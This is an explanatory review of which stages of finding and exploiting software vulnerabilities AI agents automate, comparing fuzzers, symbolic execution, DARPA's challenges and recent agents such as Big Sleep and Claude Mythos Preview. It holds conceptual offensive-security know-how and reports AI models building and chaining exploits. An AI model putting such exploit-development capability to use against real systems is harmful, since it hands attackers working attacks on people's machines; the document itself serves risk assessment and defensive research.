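# Which stages of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities AI agents automate

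## The four stages from a software flaw to a usable attack

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that someone could use to break its security. Attackers use vulnerabilities to steal data, take over machines or knock services offline, and defenders look for the same flaws to repair them first. Turning a flaw into a usable attack takes four stages of work: finding the flaw, confirming that it is real and serious, writing an exploit (an input that takes advantage of the flaw), and making the exploit reliable enough to use on a real target. For a long time, specialists did most of this work by hand, with help from automatic tools such as fuzzers, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to detect failures.

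AI agents now do a growing part of this work. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 papers, describes an agent as a large language model working in a loop. The model observes the current state, picks an action such as running a scanner, carries it out, and reasons over the result before choosing the next step. The review also found that researchers use the word "agent" loosely, sometimes for a single model with a few tools and sometimes for a team of models with separate roles.

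It matters which of the four kinds of work agents change most, because the risks differ. A model that only finds bugs gives its user a list of suspected flaws, which a software maintainer can act on but an attacker still has to turn into a working exploit. A model that builds working exploits gives its user most of an attack, and it can start from flaws that other people have already published. Yet people call both models "cyber capable", and even specialist documents conflate the two abilities. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, has a passage whose heading is about discovering unknown vulnerabilities, but whose first sentence concerns the "discovery of zero-day exploits". A vulnerability is already in the code, whereas somebody has to build an exploit. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities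 overhyped?* (2026) separates the two abilities at the outset and warns against conflating them.

### The stages and their products

The easiest way to tell the stages apart is by what each one produces.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | When it is done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static bug finding | The program's code | A suspected flaw, with a location and a reason for the suspicion | Someone else could go to that spot and test the claim |
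| Dynamic triage | A suspected flaw and a running copy of the program | A confirmed flaw, free of duplicates and graded for severity | The failure recurs on demand and someone has judged how bad it is |
| Exploit development | A confirmed flaw | An input that gives an attacker a forbidden capability | A test demonstrates that capability |
| Weaponization | A working exploit | An exploit ready for use in an operation | It works reliably on the systems that real targets run |

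An imaginary photo viewer can illustrate the four stages. Its parser, the part that reads an image file and sorts the contents into memory, has a memory error that makes the program write outside the space it set aside for certain malformed files. Static bug finding ends when a person or a tool has read the code and can point to lines that look wrong. The suspicion may be mistaken, since a check elsewhere in the program may reject every such file before it reaches those lines. Dynamic triage ends with a file that crashes the viewer every time, and with the knowledge that three other reports describe the same flaw. Exploit development ends with a file that gives its sender control of the viewer on a test machine. Weaponization ends with a file that does so nearly every time on the versions and devices that the intended victims have.

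This division follows an older account of how attackers work. *Chaff Bugs* (Hu, Hu and Dolan-Gavitt, 2018) describes a four-step workflow in which attackers find bugs, triage them for exploitability, develop exploits for the promising ones, and deploy those exploits against targets. Defenders share only the first half of this workflow. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) sets out a life cycle that goes from discovering a flaw, to producing an input that reproduces it, to patching it. A maintainer of the photo viewer can fix the parser once the crash file exists, and usually needs nothing from the last two rows of the table.

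The terms "static" and "dynamic" come from program analysis. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) defines static analysis as reasoning about code without executing it, and dynamic analysis as observing a program while it runs. The paper adds that static analysis over-approximates, meaning that it allows for more behaviour than the program can show. Some of its warnings therefore concern things that never happen, which is why the triage stage exists. Fuzzing does not fit neatly into the table, because a fuzzer finds a flaw by making the program fail, so its first output is already a crash.

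### Terms that recur

*Vulnerability*, by CERT/CC, a long-established centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, defines the term broadly as any conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a security policy. This includes careless configuration and bad interactions between systems as well as mistakes in code. A narrower sense, flaws in the software itself, is more useful here because most of the evidence on AI agents concerns such flaws.

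A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers do not know about. An n-day is one that somebody has already disclosed or patched. *Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026) counts a flaw as a zero-day if it affects the latest release and no public document described it when the paper's system found it. With an n-day, other people have already found the flaw and done much of the work to confirm it, and the patch shows where it was. An attacker can therefore start at the third stage. Machines remain vulnerable until their owners install the patch, an interval that Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) calls the "patch gap". As Epoch AI observes, an attack needs both a discovered weakness and an exploit for it, but the same attacker need not supply both.

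A proof of concept is an input that demonstrates a flaw by triggering it, usually causing a crash, but does not give anyone control of the program. A mitigation is a built-in defence that makes a flaw harder to exploit. Examples are memory randomization, which puts a program's data in unpredictable places, and a sandbox, which isolates part of a program from the rest of the machine.

An oracle is the automatic check that decides whether an attempt succeeded. The most common one in this field is the sanitizer, a set of checks compiled into a test build of a program that report memory errors as they happen. Sanitizers work well for flaws like the one in the parser, but they are of little use for flaws that cause no memory error, such as a login page that lets in the wrong person. Shakevsky and colleagues therefore built oracles that look for the attacker's gain directly, by checking whether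 an attempt read a protected file, ran code or got past a login.

Oracles also shape what researchers study. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) mapped papers on security agents to the stages of attack and defence and found research concentrated where immediate feedback can validate success. Vulnerability discovery led with 52 papers. A suspicion alone offers no such feedback, so benchmark designers often score bug finding by requiring a crash, which moves the test into dynamic triage. Success is even harder to check at the last stage in the table, because only testing an exploit across the variety of real targets can fully show whether it works on them.

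Writers use "weaponization" in at least three senses, so a statement that AI "helps with weaponization" can mean quite different things. In the strict sense used in the table, weaponization begins once a working exploit exists. Axios uses "weaponizing" for turning a known flaw into an exploit, which is exploit development. The Cyberattack Chain, a seven-stage model from the defence company Lockheed Martin, puts weaponization second, before delivery and exploitation. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) sorts observed misuse of AI by that chain, and its examples of weaponization include generating fake company profiles and help with malicious scripts.

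### Why a crash is not an exploit

A proof of concept shows that a bug is reproducible or reachable, but not that an attacker could do harm with it, as *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) points out. When the crash file stops the photo viewer, the person who sent it still hasn't read any data and can't run code on the victim's machine. The attacker's final goal is arbitrary code execution, the ability to run code of their choice on the target, which they reach through a series of partial gains.

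For this reason, *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures exploitation as a series of steps. The benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, checks for 16 separate capabilities in five tiers, from reaching the faulty code to gaining full control. Lee and Brumley object to earlier tests that counted a crash as success, because those tests give the same result for a model that can only cause a crash and one that can go further. In their May 2026 results, publicly available models routinely crashed the target but almost never gained full control.

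There is also a formal version of the distinction. *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation*, cited here as *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (2019), compares a program V, as its authors wrote it, with V↓, the compiled form that a machine runs. Write B for behaviour. An attack A on the compiled program is an exploit if no surrounding code C in the source language could bring about matching behaviour:

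A is an exploit of V if there is no C such that B(C[V]) corresponds to B(A[V↓]).

An exploit makes the running program do something that its source code, read by the rules of its own language, could never do. This definition fits memory errors like the parser's. It fits logic flaws less well, because the mistake is in the source code and the program may do exactly what that code specifies. Shakevsky and colleagues use a more practical test that covers both kinds of flaw. They call a flaw exploitable if it gives an attacker a new capability on a deployed system.

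Many real bugs fail that test, and Shakevsky and colleagues give several reasons. The test setup that produced the crash may have had privileges that an attacker would lack, a mitigation may block the way from the crash to anything useful, or the flaw may give an attacker too little, such as the ability to read a single byte beyond the permitted range. Hu and colleagues add the null pointer dereference, a common mistake in which a program tries to use an empty memory address. On systems that keep the lowest region of memory off limits, this mistake can only crash the program.

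Telling harmless bugs from dangerous ones is hard, and Hu and colleagues tried to use that difficulty as a defence. They automatically added thousands of bugs to real programs, including the web server nginx, and designed each bug so that it could at worst crash the program. The triage tools of the time still classified the bugs as exploitable, and an attacker who found one would probably waste days on it. The experiment also shows that a crash alone reveals little about the bug that caused it.

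Sometimes a crash is itself the harm. Crashing a photo viewer is a nuisance, but if a server that must stay up uses the same parser, a stranger could shut the service down. Shakevsky and colleagues count that as an attacker capability, while Hu and colleagues restrict their method to programs that can crash on a bad input without affecting other users. A bug that is useless alone may also be useful when combined with others, so "not exploitable" often means only that nobody has yet found a use for the bug. Epoch AI cites two security companies, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, that saw Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview combine low-severity bugs into high-severity exploits.

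### Automation and uplift

Automation is the share of a stage that an agent completes without human help. Uplift is how much more a person or team can do with the agent than with the tools they already had. Published results tend to report automation, but arguments about risk mostly depend on uplift.

Automation and uplift can differ widely, as two hypothetical cases show. Suppose an agent working alone confirms 90 out of 100 suspected flaws, and an older tool with the same budget would have confirmed 85. The agent has automated 90 percent of the task, but the uplift is only five flaws. Another agent might produce working exploits for only 10 of 100 confirmed flaws, when the team using it would have produced one in the same time without it. That agent has automated 10 percent of the task, but the team's output has grown tenfold. Agents can therefore take over almost all of a stage that fuzzers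 already handled well without greatly changing what people can do.

Rodriguez and colleagues, writing for Google DeepMind, distinguish capability uplift, which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which increases the scale and speed of attacks. They propose measuring how long an agent takes on a task against a baseline of humans and non-AI tools, how often it succeeds, how much expertise its user still needs, and how easily it can repeat the task on other targets. They focus on bottlenecks, the stages that are hardest for an attacker. Making other stages easier helps the attacker much less.

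How much an agent adds depends on its user's skill. An agent that writes simple exploits greatly helps a novice who could not have written any, but it may only save an expert some time. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers' safety frameworks mostly consider low-skilled attackers, and companies have not agreed on what counts as "significant" uplift, a term several of those frameworks use. Differences in spending also make it harder to compare models. Companies that used Mythos Preview to check their software reported a sharp rise in vulnerabilities in spring 2026, but Epoch AI notes that spending on the search rose steeply at the same time, so earlier models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

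### When one agent works across the stages

Agents often mix the stages in the table instead of completing them in order. In the workflow that Bajaj and colleagues describe, an agent first studies the target and narrows the search to certain kinds of flaw. It then forms a hypothesis about a specific flaw and may write an input to test it. If the test fails, the agent drops the hypothesis or gathers more evidence and tries again. It may read the parser's code, run the photo viewer and revise its hypothesis within a few minutes, and may repeat this many times before it reports anything. Static bug finding and dynamic triage then become one activity, so it makes little sense to measure the time spent on each.

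Triage and exploit development also overlap, because the most convincing proof that a flaw is serious is an exploit for it. Antiproof, the system that Shakevsky and colleagues built, first requires a demonstration that the flaw exists, then a second one that it gives an attacker some capability on a realistic copy of the target. Epoch AI attributes Mythos Preview's low number of false alarms partly to its skill at writing exploits, since attempting an exploit tests whether the suspected flaw is real. A model that gets better at writing exploits can therefore appear in the statistics to have become better at finding bugs.

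The four stages still have different products: a suspicion, a repeatable crash, a demonstrated capability and an exploit that works on real targets. This is true regardless of who or what makes them, and in what order. If an evaluation records which of these an agent produced, readers can attribute the result to a stage. If it reports only a final success rate, a failure might mean that the agent never noticed the flaw or that it was one step from finishing.

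### Four positions

Researchers and companies draw different conclusions from this evidence. Three of the positions below are competing answers to where agents help most. The fourth is about what still holds attackers back and is compatible with any of them. Epoch AI's analysis lends support to both the second and the third.

1. Agents add most to finding bugs, because they bring specialist knowledge of many kinds of software to a search that used to depend on scarce human experts, a view that Bajaj and colleagues and *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) both support.
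2. Agents add most to confirming and ranking bugs, because suspected flaws are now plentiful and the expert time to check them is not, the bottleneck that Shakevsky and colleagues set out to remove.
3. Agents add most to writing exploits, because that is where the newest models have moved furthest beyond their predecessors, as Cheng and colleagues argue from Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview.
4. The limits now lie in putting exploits to use, because a growing supply of known flaws has not brought a matching growth in attacks: Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, could confirm real-world exploitation of only 14 out of 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI help, about the usual rate.

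## What fuzzers and program analysis automated before language models

How much an agent helps depends on what its user could already do without it. By about 2022, tools that didn't use language models were finding thousands of memory errors in popular open-source software, with little human help after setup. They also removed many of the duplicate crashes these errors caused. They were much worse at writing exploits, which they managed only for a few kinds of flaw in small programs, mostly without the usual defences. Most of this work relied on static analysis, fuzzing and symbolic execution.

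### Static analysis

Many static analysers follow data through code. Someone marks some places as sources, where outside data comes in, and others as sinks, where bad data could do damage. The tool traces how values pass from one variable or function to the next, and reports any route from a source to a sink that lacks an adequate check. In the imaginary photo viewer, the image width recorded in the file is a source, and the instruction that copies pixels into memory is a sink. If the width determines how much the viewer copies, and nothing compares it with the space available, the tool issues a warning.

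The tool never runs the viewer, so it can examine code that rarely runs, such as code that handles unusual errors. It also raises false alarms because it usually considers both branches when it cannot determine which one the program will take.

Better engineering can reduce these false alarms but can't eliminate them without missing real flaws. According to Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, no algorithm can correctly answer a nontrivial question about behaviour for every program. To see why, suppose someone had a perfect detector of memory errors. For any program P, they could build a new program that runs P in a protected area and then triggers a memory error. The new program would reach that error only if P finishes, so the detector would reveal whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for all programs.

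Tool builders must therefore accept missed flaws, false alarms, or cases where the tool gives no answer. Static analysers usually tolerate false alarms. *Automatic Exploit Generation* (2014), by the Carnegie Mellon University group that built the AEG and Mayhem tools, explains that these tools instead report only exploits that work, but miss some exploitable flaws.

Static analysis of source code is also a poor guide to severity. In the same article's example, a program writes 12 bytes into an array declared to hold 11. This breaks the rules of C but is unlikely to help an attacker, because most compilers add a few spare bytes after the array, which the source code doesn't show. The program's purpose usually isn't in the source code either, so a tool can't recognize that a login page admits the wrong person unless someone has written down who should get in.

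### Fuzzing

Fuzzing produces far fewer false alarms, because a fuzzer runs the program and reports only failures that actually happen. Most modern fuzzers are coverage-guided, meaning that they record which parts of the code each input reaches. They repeat a simple loop:

1. Pick an input from a stored collection, which may start with a few ordinary files.
2. Change it at random.
3. Run the program on the changed input and record which code it reaches.
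4. Report the input if the program fails, and store it if it reached new code.

Storing those inputs lets the fuzzer progress in small steps. A random string of bytes is almost never a valid image, but one altered file may pass the viewer's first check, and a further change to that file may pass the second. Sanitizers help the fuzzer find many more bugs because they report memory errors, many of which otherwise have no visible effect. *SyzRetrospector* (Bursey, Amiri Sani and Qian) explains, for example, that a use-after-free, where a program keeps using memory it has already given back, would not normally cause a crash, so a fuzzer would miss it without a sanitizer.

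Google has run this loop for open-source projects since December 2016, through a service called OSS-Fuzz. After five months, *OSS-Fuzz* (Chang, Arya and colleagues, 2017) reported that the service was processing 10 trillion inputs a day for 47 projects and had found more than 1,000 bugs, including 264 potential vulnerabilities. By May 2025, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* project page, it had helped to find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs or crashes across 1,000 projects. Google added language models to the service late. The total number of vulnerabilities already exceeded 11,000 in November 2024, when Infosecurity Magazine's *Google OSS-Fuzz Harnesses AI to Expose 26 Hidden Security Vulnerabilities* described those 26 as among the first that the service had found with generative AI.

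Even at this scale, a fuzzer struggles with checks for an exact value. If the photo viewer accepts only files that contain one particular eight-byte value, a file with a nearly correct value reaches no new code, so the fuzzer gets no signal that it was close. There are 2⁶⁴ possible values, and trying them all at 10 trillion inputs a day would take about 5,000 years. Engineers can get around such a check by supplying a valid sample file, but they have to know that they need one.

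For most projects, fuzzers also depend on a person to write a harness, a small program that passes the fuzzer's inputs to one part of the target code. A fuzzer can't test code that no harness reaches, however long it runs.

Google's syzbot, which has fuzzed the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) day and night since 2017, shows how much this preparation matters. It builds its tests from handwritten descriptions of system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. Over seven years it reported more than 6,700 bugs, about 2.6 a day, and developers patched nearly 5,500 of them. Bursey and colleagues wanted to know how long such bugs had been beyond its reach, so they split the delay before each discovery into two parts:

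D1 = revealing date − introducing date

D2 = finding date − revealing date

A bug's revealing date is the first day on which syzbot could have triggered it. To find this date, the researchers recreated syzbot's past set-ups and tested 695 bugs on them. Syzbot had been unable to trigger 68 percent of the bugs for at least some time, and 40 percent for more than 258 days.

Some bugs existed for years before syzbot could detect them. A memory leak in one file system dated from 2014, but syzbot could not test that file system until people added descriptions of the necessary system calls in September 2020. It found the leak 57 days later. A fault in a USB driver had existed since 2015 without causing a crash. Developers added a warning for it in May 2021, and syzbot reported the fault two days later. In both cases, most of the delay was spent waiting for this human work, and an attacker might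 have been able to exploit bugs like these in the meantime. Syzbot missed other bugs because a different bug kept crashing the kernel first.

### Symbolic execution

Symbolic execution deals with the exact-value problem by treating the input as a set of unknowns. The tool follows a path through the program and collects the conditions that an input must meet to take that path. Suppose the photo viewer reaches its faulty lines only if the file's eight-byte code b equals a fixed value s and the image width w is greater than 4,096. The path formula is then:

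(b = s) ∧ (w > 4096)

The symbol ∧ means "and". A constraint solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy such formulas, can produce a suitable file almost immediately. If no values satisfy the formula, no input can take that path.

The main difficulty is the number of paths. Each branch can double it, so 30 independent branches in a row give 2³⁰ paths, more than a billion, and loops can make the number infinite. The tool has to choose which paths to try, so it may never reach a bug deep inside a large program.

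Formulas can also become too hard to solve. The Carnegie Mellon group ran 5.6 million solver queries in one experiment, and 99.98 percent of those the solver completed took a second or less. The rare exceptions can still prevent an analysis from succeeding, and they tend to come from programs that use complex functions such as hashes, which scramble their inputs.

Symbolic execution also requires an accurate model of the processor and of everything outside the program. According to *Automatic Exploit Generation*, the group kept finding mistakes in its description of a single family of processor instructions for almost a year. Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues (2012), in *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code*, modelled about 30 Linux system calls and acknowledged that larger programs would need more.

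### Sorting the crashes

Fuzzers usually produce many more crashes than there are bugs. The Carnegie Mellon group ran a very simple fuzzer on the 1,168 programs in one directory of Debian, a version of Linux, and got 756 crashes in about 13 minutes. The researchers compared the instructions where the programs failed and the function calls that led there, and traced the crashes to 52 distinct bugs. Only five of these let an attacker take control of the program.

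syzbot does much of this sorting automatically. As its documentation, syzkaller's *syzbot*, explains, it merges similar-looking crashes into one report and tries to write a short program that reproduces the failure. It then uses that program to search older versions of the kernel for the change that introduced the bug. It tests each version 10 times, because many bugs depend on timing, and a single crash is enough to mark the version as faulty.

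Deduplication by appearance can produce several reports for one bug, since a bug can show up in more than 50 different ways, according to the documentation. It can also combine two different bugs that look alike, because syzbot adds crashes from one to the other's report while that report remains open. Developers correct some of these errors by marking reports as duplicate or invalid. Crashes that syzbot cannot reproduce go into a moderation queue before they reach the main kernel mailing lists.

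Ranking bugs remained largely a human job. Biggers (2019), in *Open syzbot reports by kernel subsystem*, described a "huge number" of open reports and wrote a script to order them by rough clues such as how recently the crash had occurred. As recently as July 2026, in an exchange that appears in Handa (2026), *Re: Policy regarding linux-next only changes*, the kernel developer Theodore Ts'o wished that syzbot would help people be more selective about which bugs to fix. Handa replied that a minor bug can prevent the discovery of a critical one elsewhere, so even a good ranking by severity would not determine which bug to fix first.

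Tools that tried to judge exploitability automatically were not reliable either, as the harmless bugs that Hu and colleagues planted had shown.

### Automatic exploit generation

The Carnegie Mellon group set out to automate exploit writing with symbolic execution. Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues (2011), in *AEG*, defined an exploit as an input x that satisfies two conditions:

bug(x) ∧ exploit(x)

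AEG looked for an input that would make the program break a safety rule, for example by writing outside the memory set aside for it, and then run the attacker's code. A tool that looks for crashes needs only the first condition. AEG passed both conditions to a constraint solver, then ran the program on the result to check that the exploit worked.

AEG produced 16 exploits for 14 open-source programs, taking just under two minutes on average. Two of the exploits used previously unreported flaws. The researchers picked the programs from public lists of known vulnerabilities, and their results include only those where AEG succeeded, so the figures are not a success rate.

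AEG also worked under favourable conditions. It needed the program's source code and handled only two classes of flaw: stack overflows, in which data overruns the memory that a running function uses for its temporary values, and format string flaws, in which a program treats outside text as instructions for formatting its output. AEG needed no hints about the input for 10 of the 16 exploits, but the user had to specify part of the input for five and supply a complete request for the last one.

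Mayhem, which the group presented in 2012, removed the need for source code. It generated exploits for 29 programs, 22 on Linux and seven on Windows, taking from two seconds to nearly four hours for each. Two of the exploited flaws were previously unknown. For 10 of the programs, the user gave Mayhem an input that already crashed the target, so it only developed the exploit for a flaw that someone else had found.

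Mayhem also wrote exploits for four of the five exploitable bugs from the Debian experiment, each in under 30 seconds. It failed on the fifth because a single condition overwhelmed the solver. The researchers saw that the condition was redundant, which Mayhem's own simplifier had not detected. Once they removed it, Mayhem finished in less than five seconds.

Neither tool was designed to defeat the main mitigations of the time, which were memory randomization and a rule that stops the processor from running data as code. Cha and colleagues expected these defences to stop most of Mayhem's exploits. The group's separate tool, Q, could often adapt an exploit to get past both, but it relied on programs leaving some of their code at predictable addresses, which was common in 2013.

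The exploits were also far from ready for operational use. AEG built each one for a particular system, though it could allow for small differences in how a user started the program. Avgerinos and colleagues warned that an exploit might fail on a copy of the same program built with a different compiler. *Automatic Exploit Generation* described the field as "in its infancy" and a long way from producing weapons-grade exploits for arbitrary programs. As of February 2013, the tools could typically handle programs the size of common Linux utilities, but not web browsers or document readers.

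Researchers disagreed about how far the approach could go. Sceptics pointed to its trouble with large programs and the lack of exploits for use-after-free flaws. The Carnegie Mellon group was more optimistic, noting that eight years earlier such techniques could analyse only a single API call. Heelan, in *PhD Thesis: Greybox Automatic Exploit Generation for Heap Overflows in Language Interpreters*, concluded that similar work from 2009 was useful on devices with few protections, but was not a reasonable way to generate exploits for real-world systems.

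Later research did not remove these restrictions. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier automatic methods often assumed a particular class of flaw or a fixed form of exploit. Others assumed that certain defences were off or that the program's memory layout was known.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

The largest public test of these methods was the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Communications of the ACM reported that the contest had a budget of $55 million and that seven of more than 100 teams qualified for the final. Their machines competed in August 2016 for more than eight hours without human help. Each machine had to find flaws in unfamiliar programs, exploit them in its opponents' copies and patch its own copies.

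Mayhem, a system from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, and Mechanical Phish, from the team Shellphish, came third (DARPA, 2016). The *Survey of Automated Vulnerability Detection and Exploit Generation Techniques* (2017) covers both systems and treats fuzzing and symbolic execution as their underlying methods. The two methods complement each other because a fuzzer can test easy inputs quickly, while symbolic execution can find inputs that pass a difficult check.

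The detailed results were modest. *Re: DARPA CGC Recap* (Auto, 2017) quotes summary figures that the security researcher Chris Eagle posted to a mailing list. The machines proved flaws in 20 of the 82 sets of programs that the organizers fielded. In at least five of the 20, they found flaws that the programs' authors had not intended. Most of the flaws were stack overflows. Eagle judged that only one success involved genuine corruption of the heap, the area of memory that a program allocates in pieces as it runs. Heap corruption was unusually hard to achieve in the contest because each program managed its heap in a way that the competitors had never seen.

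In other respects the contest was easier than reality. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) note in *SoK*, a study of DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge, that the 2016 machines attacked custom programs on DECREE, a special operating system. The contest showed that machines could find, exploit and patch some flaws without human help, but it provided little evidence about exploits for commercial software.

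Mayhem then competed against expert human teams at the DEF CON hacking conference. DARPA's programme manager, Mike Walker, had predicted that "any finish for the machine save last place would be shocking". Mayhem finished last, although it was briefly ahead of some of the human teams. DARPA's announcement, *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), still called the everyday work of finding and countering bugs "effectively artisanal".

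### The baseline at each stage

The table below shows what tools could do by about 2022. AI agents have more room to help with the work that still needed an expert than with finding another crash in a well-tested parser. That expert work included preparing a new target for fuzzing, judging how serious a crash is, and exploiting a heap flaw with modern defences switched on.

| Stage | Automated by about 2022 | Still needed an expert | Why |
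|---|---|---|---|
| Static bug finding | Searching large amounts of code for known patterns and for unchecked routes from outside data to risky operations | Separating real flaws from false alarms; recognizing flaws that depend on a program's purpose | No analysis can be both complete and free of false alarms, and code rarely states what the program should allow |
| Dynamic triage | Triggering memory errors on a huge scale, reproducing many of them, merging similar crashes and tracing some to the change that caused them | Writing harnesses and system-call descriptions; correcting duplicates; judging severity | Fuzzers test only the code that people connect them to, one bug can cause many different crashes, and a crash reveals little about possible harm |
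| Exploit development | Exploits for stack overflows and format string flaws in small programs, usually without modern mitigations and sometimes with hints | Most heap and use-after-free flaws; browsers and other large programs; getting past several mitigations | The number of paths grows too fast, some formulas are too hard to solve, and the tools relied on exploit forms that people had specified in advance |
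| Weaponization | Allowing for small differences within one known system; adapting some exploits to the mitigations of the early 2010s | Nearly everything else, including reliability across versions and devices | The tools built and checked each exploit on one configuration, while real targets vary |

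## The case that agents add most to finding bugs

Fuzzers and static analysers missed many flaws, which human experts had to find by reading the code. Few people have that skill, and large programs run to millions of lines.

Supporters of the first position argue that agents add most here because they can read code for its meaning. A language model can infer from function names, comments and documentation that only administrators should reach a certain page, and then check whether anyone else can. It can notice the mistake even though the program never crashes. A model can also reason about states the program rarely reaches. If the imaginary photo viewer fails only when a compressed part of the file unpacks into text of a particular format, a fuzzer that changes bytes at random may never produce such a file. A model can read the unpacking code and work out what the file has to contain.

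Agents are also cheap to multiply. A thousand of them can each read a different file, and repeating a search gives further chances of success. If one run finds a given flaw with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of n runs finds it is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each run has a 5 percent chance of finding the flaw, 50 independent runs would find it about 92 percent of the time. Real agents do worse because their runs aren't independent. In tests by Shi and colleagues, an agent that failed a task usually failed again on a second attempt by making similar mistakes, unless it received feedback on the first.

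### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA returned to automated bug finding with the AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. Seven of 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. Their systems worked for about 143 hours without human help to find and repair flaws in real open-source C and Java projects. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. The organizers planted 63 flaws and wrote most of them by hand so that models could not have memorized them in training. To get credit for finding a flaw, a system had to supply an input that triggered it, so the contest tested bug finding and part of triage together.

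The seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37 and 25 percent. The finalists also found 18 real, unplanted flaws and patched 11. Zhang and colleagues, who later analysed the contest's records, count 25 real flaws and 12 patches.

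DARPA also reported an average cost of about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any successful submission as a task, whether it is a triggering input, a patch, a verdict on an existing bug report or a bundle of linked findings, so the figure is not the cost of finding one vulnerability. The teams spent about $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on language models. Dividing the total by the 54 planted and 18 real flaws gives roughly $5,000 per flaw, although the money also paid for the patches and for several teams finding the same flaw. That is still within the range of bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which DARPA puts at hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

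Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same planted flaws to separate AI's contribution from that of older methods. They gave the fuzzer favourable conditions, using only harnesses that could reach a flaw and running each harness three times on 16 processor cores for up to six hours. The fuzzer found more than half of the flaws.

| Language | Planted flaws | Plain fuzzing found | AI systems added | Neither found |
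|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 30 | 8 | 2 |
| Java | 23 | 4 | 14 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 34 | 22 | 7 |

In C, where fuzzers were already strong, the AI systems found little more. They made a much larger difference in Java, where inputs often have to follow stricter rules and some flaws make a program hang instead of crash. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the 22 additional finds to language models. Three teams added little except models to basic fuzzing, and all three found several flaws the fuzzer had missed. The models worked out complicated file formats from the source code and got past checks that involved text encodings or compression. They failed when an input had to pass through several cryptographic steps, because small errors in their reasoning accumulated.

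The models also had help with many of these finds. In 15 of the 22 cases, the task pointed the systems to a recent code change that contained the flaw. Those changes were 163 to 1,407 lines long, while the projects had up to 4.9 million lines. When the systems had to search a whole project, the seven teams together found only seven flaws that the fuzzer had missed, a much less impressive number than 54. This may understate what the models could do, since several systems broke down partway through, probably because of mundane problems such as full disks.

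### Language models as helpers for fuzzers

All seven finalists ran fuzzers alongside their language models, and six had the models write small programs that generated starting inputs for the fuzzers. The fuzzer still does the searching, while the model supplies the knowledge of file formats that an engineer used to provide. Five teams also passed their models' attempts, including failed ones, to the fuzzers, hoping that a small random change would turn a near miss into a success.

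Models can also write harnesses, which could let fuzzers test code they have never reached and shorten delays like those that Bursey and colleagues measured. The 26 vulnerabilities that Google's OSS-Fuzz team credited to generative AI in 2024 came from harnesses that a model had written or improved. The AI Cyber Challenge adds little evidence, because its organizers did not score five projects that lacked harnesses.

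These results support the first position, though for a different reason than its supporters usually stress. The improvement comes from removing the need for human preparation, and the fuzzer can still report only the failures its checks detect.

### Flaws in heavily tested software

Planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so discoveries in widely used software are important additional evidence. Google DeepMind built an agent called Big Sleep with Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers. Google's *A summer of security* reports that Big Sleep had found its first real flaw by November 2024. The flaw was in SQLite, a widely used database engine, and ITPro's *Google's Big Sleep AI model just found a zero-day vulnerability* reported that traditional fuzzing had missed it.

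In 2025, Google used Big Sleep to identify a critical SQLite flaw that only attackers knew about and were about to exploit. Google Cloud credits both the agent and the company's threat intelligence group, so the agent probably had clues to work from. Google then announced Big Sleep's first 20 reported vulnerabilities, most of them in open-source software such as the video library FFmpeg and the image editor ImageMagick (Deccan Chronicle, *Google’s AI Agent ‘Big Sleep’ Flags 20 Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*). The agent found and reproduced the flaws by itself, and people checked them before Google reported them (Çelebi, 2025, *Google unveils Big Sleep AI for vulnerability detection*).

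A list of 20 successes doesn't show how much code the agent searched, or what a fuzzer would have found for the same money. Results from OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, are more informative because they allow a comparison with other researchers, who were free to search the same public code with any tool. The startup AISLE used its AI system to find all 12 of the zero-days that OpenSSL announced on January 27, 2026. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a statement in which AISLE also claims credit for 13 of the 14 OpenSSL vulnerabilities that received identifiers for 2025. The comparison isn't controlled, since nobody knows how hard those other researchers tried, but such a lopsided result is hard to explain if AI adds little to bug finding.

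### CyberGym-E2E

Benchmarks can show how often agents fail as well as how often they succeed. For CyberGym-E2E, Shi and colleagues collected 920 historical vulnerabilities from 139 open-source projects. The median project has about 613,000 lines of code, and the median official fix changed seven lines in a single file. The researchers gave each agent the source code, a working build and an automatic check for crashes. They told it that the project contained a flaw but didn't describe the flaw. The agent had 90 minutes and $10 to trigger a flaw and write a patch that stopped the crash without breaking the project's tests.

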